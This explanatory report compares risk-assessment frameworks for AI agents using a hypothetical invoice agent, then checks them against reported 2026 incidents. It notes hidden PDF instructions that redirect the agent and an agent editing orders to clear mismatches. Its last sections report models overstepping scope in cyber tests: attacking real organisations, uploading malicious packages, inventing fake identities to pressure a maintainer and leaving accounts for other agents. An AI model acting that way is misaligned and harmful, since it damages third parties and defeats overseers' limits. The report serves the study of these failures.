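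The Purpose pillar can help a bank find an agent's risks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document what an agent is designed to do, what it is not designed to do, and what actions it could take. Comparing these lists would show that the invoice agent can edit orders.

Under the Risk pillar, a bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much deciding and acting the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A script that pays every matching invoice can send money to a fraudster overnight, but a colleague has a chance to correct a bad draft.

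The example depends on the colleague reading the draft, just as the approval step for large invoices depends on the employee reading the invoices. The framework distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring by someone with the authority and "practical ability to intervene". A clerk watching hundreds of payments go out in an afternoon probably can't intervene in practice, even with the authority to do so.

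The framework also includes an example method for assigning tiers, with a definition of each, but a bank can keep its own scale. The OCC emphasizes that uses with more serious consequences may warrant less autonomy, stronger controls, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

### Why agents are not a separate kind of bank risk

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they are willing to take. This is because AI can create or change risks in categories banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. If the invoice agent pays a forged invoice, the bank has an operational loss, just as it would if a clerk had paid it. With a separate category, someone would also have to decide where each loss belonged and might count it twice.

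The disadvantage is that one faulty model could cause losses in several categories, each too small to cause alarm. The OCC suggests that examiners can use the framework to trace how AI risk passes between categories, but it does not require banks to total that risk across them. Morrison Foerster lists "concentrations" among what a bank may report internally, so a careful bank could still notice, for example, that forty of its agents depend on the same model.

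Banks already had detailed guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a new version on 17 April 2026, and the OCC withdrew its 2011 guidance. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI.

There was a case for the exclusion, since the old guidance was built for deterministic statistical models, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Unlike many agents, those models always give the same answer for the same input. The article supports removing rules that did not fit but objects that the regulators put nothing in their place. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu (a former acting comptroller of the OCC), Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) add that the exclusion made it harder for regulators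 and banks to discuss agents in the same terms.

The November framework fills part of this gap. Examiners may still draw on some principles of model risk management, adapting them to an agent's consequences, its unpredictability and how often an outside supplier updates its model. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, so they still have no direct answer about what they must do about agents.

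### TrustX's twelve scores

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) offers a more mechanical method for banks and other organisations that build their own agents.

The assessor first enters the agent's name, type, industry and region, then completes a checklist of six properties, such as whether the agent pursues a goal and adapts to feedback. The checklist shows how agentic the system is but does not affect its tier. The assessor then selects an autonomy level. At L1 the user directs every action, at L3 the agent leads but consults the user, at L4 it asks for approval only in specified risky situations, and at L5 the user can only watch. Finally, the assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.

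| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | One specific task | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises only | Full authority to execute transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems or several domains |
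| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | The whole enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Orchestrates fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless data | Regulated or highly valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no information | Combines it across sessions or draws inferences |
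| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes |

Finally, the user ticks additional risk factors, such as handling personal data. These influence which controls TrustX recommends but not the tier.

Liu and colleagues describe a weighting formula, but every dimension counts equally. The framework adds the scores and divides by the number of dimensions that apply. It then assigns one of three tiers:

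- **Tier 3, high risk:** any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is L5.
- **Tier 2, medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 also lift borderline cases into this tier.
- **Tier 1, low risk:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

A system of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it. Tier 1 requires only basic measures such as documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 adds others such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval.

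### How one score changes the tier

Liu and colleagues wrote the rule for Tier 3 so that averaging could not hide a severe score. For example, their sample decision support system, which advises people who make the final decision, has eight scores of 1, three of 2, and a 3 for data sensitivity because it may use clinical or financial records. The 12 scores average 1.42. An average below 1.5 would suggest low risk, but the single 3 puts the system in Tier 3. If the system used confidential company data instead of regulated data, its data sensitivity score would drop to 2. The average would fall only slightly, to 1.33, but the system would move to Tier 2.

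The rule can also rank agents in the opposite order from their averages. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 averages 1.17 but is placed in Tier 3, while an agent that scores 2 on everything is placed in Tier 2.

The average never affects the tier. It can reach 1.5 only if some score is above 1, and any score above 1 already rules out Tier 1. A company could skip calculating the average and look only at the highest score.

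This makes TrustX so cautious that it does little to separate agents by risk. Of the seven sample agents, four land in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types counts as medium risk. An agent that books meeting rooms would land in Tier 3 if it kept a long-term memory of who likes which room.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the rule is too strict. They give the example of voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which has improved clinical efficiency despite its high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add guardrails. This argument is persuasive for actions nobody can undo, but it is hard to apply to the meeting-room agent's memory. A board that has to approve such agents may also stop paying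 attention to the dangerous ones.

The scores are subjective, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample transaction agent executes purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Scoring it 3, as the rubric prescribes, would raise its total from 15 to 17 and its tier from 2 to 3.

### What a tier leaves out

The main argument for tiers is speed. According to Hsu and colleagues, the bank BNY has more than 125 live AI uses on a platform where 20,000 employees are building agents. If a detailed assessment took two days, one person would need 250 working days to assess 125 uses. Scoring each use on twelve dimensions, at half an hour each, would take about eight working days and show the bank which uses to assess in detail first. People without security training can help with the scoring, and managers can use the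 tiers as a simple rule for when an agent needs their approval.

A tier reflects how much could go wrong with an agent, but not what could go wrong. A payment agent and a chatbot with access to medical records may both be in Tier 3, but the first needs a check on bank accounts and the second needs limits on what it reveals. If the bank hires an outside validator for both, the validator still needs to know what to look for in each. Grouping them can also make them seem more alike than they are. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors treated all AAA-rated securities as equally safe, although some were corporate bonds and others were complicated bundles of mortgages.

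Politano's *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (2026) treats tiers based on autonomy, blast radius and irreversibility as only a starting point. It supplements them by separating cause, event and impact, much as ISO does, and makes engineers responsible for the causes and business managers for the events. In one example, a customer exploits an agent's weak identity checks to claim a large refund, an event the paper classifies as fraud.

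Politano wants each incident to have exactly one primary event so that a bank does not count a loss twice. If hidden text gets the invoice agent to pay a fraudster, the event is "unauthorized execution". If the agent splits a $9,000 bill on its own initiative, the event is an "autonomous policy violation". The boundaries are less clear than he intends, since the refund fraud also involves an unauthorised transaction. A double payment fits neither category, because nobody manipulates the agent and it stays within its limits.

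### Reliability profiles for individual agents

Hsu and colleagues propose replacing a general judgement about an agent with a testable claim. Their reliability profile describes a single deployed agent, including its model, tools and login, whereas NIST's profiles adapt a framework to a whole technology. The reliability profile records the agent's autonomy tier, the setting in which it may work, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

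The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4. At T0, the agent can only read or suggest. At T2, it carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. For example, a lending agent fills in an application and pauses before it writes to any system. At T4, the agent acts without approval and software blocks any action outside its limits, as when a model declines a suspicious card payment within milliseconds.

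The bank then has to support the profile with evidence. At the lowest level of assurance, it compiles its own records. At the next, it tests the agent in the environment where it runs, and at the highest, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement can't receive the profile even if its average performance is high, much as a single score of 3 overrides the average in TrustX. A new model or tool can void the profile.

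The invoice agent would fail several of these tests, and each failure would identify a risk that a tier would not reveal. A claim about its actions fails because its service account can edit orders. A claim that it cannot exceed $5,000 fails if the limit exists only in its instructions, and a claim that employees approve large payments fails if the approval records show that they accept everything without thinking.

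The proposal is a working draft, and applying it would take far more effort than assigning a tier. It also deliberately leaves out fairness, so it would not help the small supplier with no website. A bank could reasonably use tiers to decide which agents to profile.

### Tiering the invoice agent

If the company with the invoice agent is a bank, the OCC's framework applies. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors for classifying a use: the consequence of its decisions, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of its permissions, and interdependencies.

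The $5,000 limit keeps most payments small, but the agent sends them on its own, sees bank details and has more permissions than it needs. An examiner should rank it well above a drafting tool, as in the OCC's example, but probably below an agent that approves loans or moves customers' money.

For TrustX, the engineer chooses autonomy level L4 because the agent asks for approval only when an invoice is large. She then scores the twelve dimensions.

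| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | It pays small invoices alone, but employees approve large ones |
| Decision scope | 1 | It makes decisions only about invoices |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | A false bank account saved today affects later payments |
| Action authority | 3 | It sends money |
| System reach | 3 | It reaches the web through the second agent |
| Blast radius | 2 | Its errors affect the accounts department and some suppliers |
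| Persistence | 3 | It keeps a long-term memory of suppliers |
| Reversibility | 2 | Honest suppliers return money, but fraudsters do not |
| Control authority | 2 | It directs the second agent |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | It handles personal data about self-employed suppliers |
| Aggregation risk | 3 | It combines information about suppliers from different sessions |
| Data egress paths | 3 | Data can leave through payments and web searches |

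The agent's scores total 29 and average 2.42, which puts it in Tier 3. Any one of its six scores of 3 would be enough to put it there. The company could erase the agent's memory and remove its web access without changing its tier, which makes TrustX a poor way to track gradual improvements.

If the manager raises the payment limit to $500,000, the potential consequences and financial impact rise sharply, and far fewer payments reach an employee. Under the OCC's approach, the agent should move to a higher tier. How far it moves depends partly on the bank's size, which the OCC instructs examiners to consider. A large national bank could absorb a $500,000 loss, but the same loss could cause a crisis at a small community bank.

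Under TrustX, the agent stays in Tier 3. The engineer might raise the scores for autonomy and blast radius from 2 to 3, for a total of 31 and an average of 2.58, but none of the twelve dimensions measures payment size. If the bank never receives an invoice above $500,000, the agent is effectively at L5, which also puts it in Tier 3.

The higher limit also changes which risks matter. A supplier with a $9,800 bill no longer has a reason to split it. The employee who approved large invoices without reading them no longer sees most of them, so a forged $300,000 invoice faces one less obstacle. If a supplier sends a reminder for a $100,000 invoice and the agent pays twice, the bank loses $5,000 even if it recovers 95% of the second payment. That is more than double the $2,000 a month the manager will tolerate, so the bank should start recording payments against orders before it raises the limit.

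## How the methods differ when applied to the same agent

None of the methods found every risk of the invoice agent, and they missed different ones. Three cases show the differences best: the double payment after a supplier's reminder, the small supplier whose invoices stall because it has no website, and the false bank details that end up in the agent's memory.

| Method | Starts from | Who carries it out | What it produces | Found | Missed |
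|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Map | Context and affected people | A mixed group, ideally with suppliers | A documented context and estimated impacts | Double payment, stalled supplier, split bill, hidden instructions | The false details' route into memory |
| Trait profile | Design choices | Engineers who know the design | A profile with linked risks and mitigations | Double payment, split bill, edited orders, route into memory | Stalled supplier |
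| MAESTRO and the OWASP Top 10 | System layers and known threats | A security engineer | A list of threats, which AIVSS can score | Hidden instructions, route into memory, bank details in logs, misled approvers | Double payment, stalled supplier |
| Singapore's frameworks | Capabilities, then untrusted data | An engineer, with a clerk for transactions | Rated risks, controls and a data trace | Split bill, edited orders, route into memory, double payment (through the trace) | Stalled supplier, which is not in the capability register |
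| Agencies' joint guidance | Five risk categories | Security staff | Categorised risks | The PDF software's access to payments, a limit that hidden text can override, untraceable payments | Unread approvals; also the double payment and stalled supplier, unless the team uses STPA |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Objectives, assets and risk sources | The engineer and the clerk | A risk register | Double payment, stalled supplier, false order records, unread approvals | The full route into memory |
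| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | The provider | A legal classification | Nothing, because the agent is not high-risk | Every risk, since the Act requires no search |
| Tiers (OCC and TrustX) | Consequences | Business or technical staff | A tier | High potential harm; the OCC's Purpose pillar also reveals the power to edit orders | Most specific causes |

Counting entries is not a fair way to rank the methods. The same engineer applied most of them in turn, so she already knew about hidden instructions when she filled in the ISO register. Map also benefited from who attended, because the clerk raised the double payment and a supplier raised the missing website. They might have made the same points in a MAESTRO session, but MAESTRO would not have prompted the engineer to invite them.

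### Open questions and fixed lists

A team using Map or ISO/IEC 23894 mostly answers open questions, while a team using the OWASP Top 10 or the capability register checks its agent against a ready-made list. The trait profile combines the two approaches, since engineers describe their own design and then look up its risks in a catalogue.

Open questions can bring out local knowledge, such as suppliers' habit of sending reminders under new invoice numbers, but only if someone present has it. With a list, the team depends less on what its members already know. An engineer who has never heard of prompt injection will find it in the first entry of the Top 10.

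Lists can also improve. In August 2025, Zambare and colleagues criticised OWASP's list for language models because it could not capture behaviour that emerges among several agents. Four months later, OWASP's list for agents included cascading failures. A team using that list now knows to look for such failures but still has to work out how one would spread through its own system.

### Security or wider harm

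The trait profile, MAESTRO and the OWASP Top 10 are mainly about security, but the trait profile also led the engineer to the double payment, as did taint tracing. Both exposed a missing check, without which an honest supplier could accidentally cause a double payment as easily as a fraudster could cause one deliberately.

The stalled supplier differs from the other problems because the website check itself causes the harm. A security engineer might well make this check stricter, which would leave more small suppliers waiting. Only Map, STPA and the ISO register identified the problem. Map did so by involving a supplier, STPA by considering payments that fail to happen, and the ISO register by counting fair treatment as an objective.

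### One agent or several

The engineer could use several of the methods to examine how the invoice agent and its web-searching partner affect each other. Fewer help when the agents belong to different companies, a case IMDA added to its framework in version 1.5.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* compares how well 16 frameworks cover 193 threats to systems of several agents. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Across all the frameworks, coverage was weakest for data leakage and non-determinism, which makes agents' behaviour hard to predict.

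OWASP's 65.3% is its average score as a percentage of the maximum, not the share of threats it covers. The researchers scored each threat on a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as the published averages suggest, 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below that minimum, and a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%. The researchers also report that no framework covers most of any category.

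The choice of threats also put some frameworks at a disadvantage. The researchers had generative AI propose about 1,700 candidate threats and told it to leave out risks already documented for single models, including those in NIST's publications. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how useful a framework would be for a simple system like the invoice agent.

### Results on different scales

The double payments cost about $1,200 a month. AIVSS gives the hidden instruction 9.5 out of 10, TrustX puts the agent in its highest tier, and the agent is not high-risk under the EU AI Act. These results are consistent because each rates something different: a loss, a threat, the agent itself and its intended use.

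Dhiman advises organisations to record the legal, measured and organisational results for a system separately. A system can be legally high-risk while its measured risk is modest, or the other way round. If the company merged its results into one score, the manager could no longer tell whether the score reflected a small monthly loss or a rare but expensive fraud.

Severity is easier to compare than likelihood. The engineer can put a dollar figure on most of the failures, but she couldn't use any of the methods to estimate how often to expect a hidden instruction. Under Map she left the probability blank. Under GovTech's capability register she would choose a number from 1 to 5, which looks more precise but would still be her guess. The trait profile has no scale for likelihood, and a tier reflects only potential harm.

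### When to assess the agent again

Some changes are easier to notice with one method than with another. If the company lets the invoice agent send email, the engineer has to add email to her capability list and a new exit to her data trace. If the company lets the service account create new suppliers, the capability list may change, but the trait profile stays the same because the agent still acts under a single account.

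A model update may change how the agent behaves without changing any of these descriptions. The reliability profile that Hsu and colleagues propose handles this better, because a new model can void it, and the bank then has to test the agent again. NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance also expect teams to repeat their assessments, but neither defines how large a change has to be to require a new one.

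GovTech warns that a temporary error can become permanent once an agent stores it in memory. The invoice agent could therefore become riskier between March and June even if its tools, permissions and model stay the same. The company could deal with the most dangerous case by requiring a review whenever the agent stores a new bank account.

### Voluntary, auditable or required

The company could ignore almost all of these methods without breaking a law. If the company seeks certification, an auditor can check its management system against ISO/IEC 42001. Examiners may also ask questions based on the OCC's framework if the company is a bank. Article 9 of the EU AI Act will apply only to high-risk systems, so it will not cover the invoice agent.

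Legal force is therefore a poor guide to how many risks a method will identify. Dhiman also warns against treating an ISO certificate as proof of compliance with the Act. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act's requirements apply to the particular system.

### Using other methods inside NIST's process

Some of the methods complement each other. NIST's Map sets out what an organisation should know about its system, and MAESTRO is a technique for finding out part of it. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests applying its traits within MAESTRO, so a company could use all three together. In *Who Governs the Machine*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note that NIST's framework provides functions but does not list the risks of the accounts and credentials that AI systems use, and they offer a taxonomy of 37 such risks.

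*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) also treats NIST's framework and MAESTRO as complementary. It points out that even after a company has used both, the running system still has to determine how the controls combine.

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) shows how the methods could fit together. It describes an open-source platform for running and supervising agents that assigns specialised methods to three of NIST's four functions.

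| NIST function | Method | What happens on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The platform's own security controls | It blocks software and agents whose origin or identity it cannot verify |
| Map | MAESTRO | Engineers sort the components into seven layers, a directory lists every agent, and one gateway handles all actions on outside systems |
| Measure | AIVSS and SSVC | AIVSS scores a problem, and a decision tree based on SSVC selects a response |
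| Manage | The Cloud Security Alliance's red teaming guide | A second agent checks the first agent's plans, and the platform can cut off its network access |

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gives a security team a decision instead of another score. The decision might be to keep tracking a problem or to isolate the agent at once.

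On this platform, the invoice agent would have to send every payment and every change to an order through the gateway. The engineer could then see in the log that the agent had edited an order, even if she had never checked its permissions. The gateway would still allow a duplicate payment, because it checks requests against lists of permitted actions and limits on their frequency, and an ordinary payment to a known supplier would satisfy both.

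AAGATE also shows that replacing a process with a technique can leave out part of the process. Huang and colleagues divide the work of Map among ten roles, including security, privacy and a product owner. The work still includes documenting the system's context, but none of the roles represents the people the system affects, whom NIST wants organisations to consult. For the invoice agent, that would leave out the supplier who raised the issue of the missing website. An AI agent holds one of the ten roles and is responsible for the limits that trigger its own kill switch, although an executive remains accountable.

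A new version of a scoring method can also change the severity rating of the same problem. One of the scoring examples is a suspicious change in the software supply chain, with a conventional CVSS score of 9.3 and a score of only 1.0 for the agent's features. The early version of AIVSS that Huang and colleagues used gives a total of 5.0, which is consistent with averaging the two scores and multiplying by 0.97. At that score, the platform tracks the problem and notifies its owner. Under the formula in version 0.8, the same inputs would give 9.3 + (10 − 9.3) × 0.1 × 0.97 = 9.4, assuming that the feature score has the same meaning and there are no mitigations. The problem would move from Medium to Critical. A company that connects several methods therefore has to recheck its decision rules whenever one of the methods changes.

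Huang and colleagues call their selection of methods a "hypothesis" about what a complete set would contain. They have built a prototype but do not test whether the combination finds more risks than the individual methods do. Huang also created MAESTRO, so its selection for Map is not an independent endorsement.

### What crosswalks show about agents

A crosswalk is a table that matches one framework's entries to another's. Companies use them to avoid repeating work. For instance, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with mappings to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's Generative AI Profile and the EU AI Act, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026).

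There is demand for a more unified approach. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Among its priorities, a risk management framework for agentic AI came tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. The paper also calls for harmonised terminology. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from these recommendations.

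The most detailed crosswalk for agents comes from Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. Eticas, their employer, audits AI systems. They compared their taxonomy with 18 frameworks and graded each match as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. For bias and fairness, 12 frameworks had at least a close match. For agentic AI, only five did:

- AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents;
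- the Cloud Security Alliance's agentic profile;
- the OWASP Top 10 for agents;
- AIR 2024, a list of risks from regulations and company policies;
- IBM's AI Risk Atlas.

The EU AI Act and NIST's framework had weaker matches. The other 11 frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's Generative AI Profile, had none.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. Laws and standards take years to negotiate, while companies began deploying agents on a large scale within about 18 months. The explanation is plausible, but in their own table AIR 2024 has a close match even though it predates the frameworks written for agents. Eticas also has a commercial interest in showing that compliance with the older frameworks is not enough.

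The weak match with NIST's framework is consistent with one of the invoice agent's results, since Map did not lead the group to trace false bank details into the agent's memory. But Map did help them find the double payment and the stalled supplier. The OWASP Top 10 did not help them find either, despite its close match. The crosswalk measures whether a framework names the risks of agents, but a team can also find a risk by answering an open question that doesn't name it.

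### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository compares frameworks more broadly, covering AI risks of every kind. Its researchers collect published risk frameworks and sort the risks in them into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The first version, in August 2024, drew on 43 frameworks. In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the fourth version, which added nine frameworks and brought the total to over 1,700 risks.

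In an edition of *The AI Risk Repository* with 65 documents, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found that the documents covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 19. Their figures show how often other authors had written about risks like those of the invoice agent, though the matches are approximate.

| Risk of the invoice agent | Closest subdomain | Share of documents |
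|---|---|---|
| Double payment | Lack of capability or robustness | 56% |
| Order edited to clear a mismatch | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 48% |
| Hidden instruction in a PDF | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% |
| Approver who stops reading | Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% |
| Stalled supplier | Unequal performance across groups | 17% |
| False details passed on by the second agent | Multi-agent risks | 5% |

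The threat lists for agents have almost the opposite strengths. The engineer found the false details with MAESTRO but missed the double payment, although more than half of the documents cover unreliable systems in some form. A team that replaces its general framework with a newer one for agents may therefore find new risks but miss some that it used to catch.

Laws and policies also pay little attention to interactions between agents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers from MIT and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classified more than 1,000 governance documents by the same subdomains. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, security vulnerabilities are among the most widely covered subdomains and multi-agent risks are among the least. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (2026) describes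 these patterns as only indicative, because a language model classified the documents and most of them are American.

In the Eticas crosswalk, Galdon Clavell and colleagues found no match for agentic AI in the repository's fourth version. But the repository's subdomain for multi-agent risks includes cascading failures, which Eticas lists under agentic AI. A blank in a crosswalk may therefore reflect a judgment that another team could have made differently.

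### Why matching categories may not cover the same risks

Matched categories can still cover different risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match their reliability category to confabulation in NIST's Generative AI Profile. The double payment is a reliability risk, but it is not confabulation. If the company relied on this match and tested only for confabulation, it would believe it had covered reliability but could still pay the same bill twice.

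Two teams may use the same name for a risk category, but one may test it much more thoroughly than the other. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show this for leaks of personal data, using published results on an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when testers gave it no example of such a disclosure, 51% after one example, and 84% after three. Two auditors could therefore both report testing for privacy leaks and reach opposite conclusions.

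Some crosswalks also match a harm to an activity. In their entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups, Galdon Clavell and colleagues call none of the ten matches exact, partly because a harm is not the same kind of thing as ISO/IEC 42001's instruction to assess impacts. They still rate that match as close, but a company can carry out an impact assessment without considering the group that the system treats badly.

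Different authors also make different matches. In AAGATE, Huang and colleagues match their Map features to Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which concerns data governance. Dhiman matches Map to both Article 10 and Article 9, which concerns risk management. He argues that such mappings have to be many-to-many, since one control may meet only part of several requirements.

Matching controls across frameworks can make a weak safeguard look stronger than it is. Dhiman groups the human oversight requirements of the EU AI Act, NIST and ISO. The company could present its approval step for large invoices as evidence under all three, even if the employee approves every invoice without reading it. Before relying on a match, the company should check whether the work it did for one framework would have revealed a known risk, such as these unread approvals, under the other.

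## Whether the methods find the risks that materialise

The invoice agent is hypothetical, so nobody can check the lists of its risks against real behaviour. Two well-documented failures of real agents in 2026 give some idea of which methods would have identified the risks beforehand.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct test would be to describe an agent to several teams as it was before a real incident, without revealing what happened, and count how many teams list the risk that materialised. No published study appears to have done this for agents. Microsoft came closest when it added seven categories to its taxonomy after a year of tests, but its own red team chose and ran those tests.

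Agreement between assessors would be useful evidence too. Suppose two teams apply the same method to the same agent and each lists 20 risks, but only eight appear on both lists. The result then depends heavily on who did the work. Nobody appears to have measured this agreement for any of the methods. GovTech's pilot of ARCvisor collected users' opinions of its accuracy, and TrustX has no empirical validation. Even high agreement wouldn't prove that a method finds the risks that materialise, because two teams can overlook the same risk.

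Companies most want to know whether agents fail less often after a team has used one of these methods. There seems to be no study of this, and one would be hard to run. If 1% of agents caused a serious incident each year and a good method halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 4,700 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies also often change their agents' models and permissions, so it would be difficult to attribute a drop in incidents to the method.

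The remaining evidence comes from individual cases, two of which are described below. Neither organisation involved has published a check of its incident against these frameworks, so matching the incidents to particular steps is a matter of interpretation. Hindsight also makes the matching easier than it would have been at the time.

### A connection that nobody knew was open

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's network. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left it connected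 to the internet, and neither company knew.

In one test, a fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits.

Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. The incidents therefore had at least two causes, an open internet connection and the models' tendency to act recklessly, and a team would need different methods to find each.

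A design review could have found the connection, but only if the reviewers had examined the system itself. A team drawing a data trace or filling in a trait profile from the documentation would have recorded "no internet access". GovTech's test for a capability is more useful because it depends on whether the agent has the means to act. A careful assessor would have tried to reach an outside address from the test machine, much as the engineer checked what the invoice agent's service account could do instead of relying on its job description. In MAESTRO, this check fits best in layer 4, which covers infrastructure. NIST's Map might also have prompted it, since the team writes down its assumptions under Map 1 and a colleague could have asked who had verified the lack of internet access.

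Sorting by consequence could have made the problem worse. Anthropic acknowledges that a test environment may appear low-risk because its scenarios are all fictional. A team that believed the connection was closed might well have given the exercise a low tier and skipped the detailed assessment.

The case also shows why coverage of real incidents is hard to measure. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A later search of some 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Most companies couldn't search on this scale, so a study based on known incidents would probably leave out many failures.

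### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, this time with deliberate internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

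In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI already knew about the internet access and had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. In ISO's terms, AISI had identified the risk source, but its analysis was out of date. NIST expects organisations to return to the Map function when capabilities change, and the Cloud Security Alliance has a step for periodic review, but an organisation can postpone both. Updating the reliability profile that Hsu and colleagues propose would have been harder to postpone, because a new model can void the existing profile.

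AISI may also have overlooked the difficulty of the task as a source of risk. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. The Cloud Security Alliance's entry on completion bias, the tendency of a planning agent to treat limits as obstacles, could have prompted AISI to ask what an agent does when it gets stuck. The mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, though, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

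One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A team assessing each run separately would not have anticipated this. IMDA's section on multi-agent risks might have helped them anticipate it, although the section mainly concerns agents that people know are connected.

### A tendency that no diagram shows

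AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was live.

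The added information did not stop Mythos 5, which continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they questioned the model directly instead, it needed about four additions to say, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, reducing the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

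Anthropic's replays of its own incidents gave somewhat different results. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it had clearer evidence that the internet was real, but it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A team could not have predicted these differences from the agents' tools and permissions.

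Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a cybersecurity task with a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
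| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

A company could therefore change its risk considerably just by replacing one of these models with another. The reasons a model stops also matter. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, so it might attack in a setting with fewer of them.

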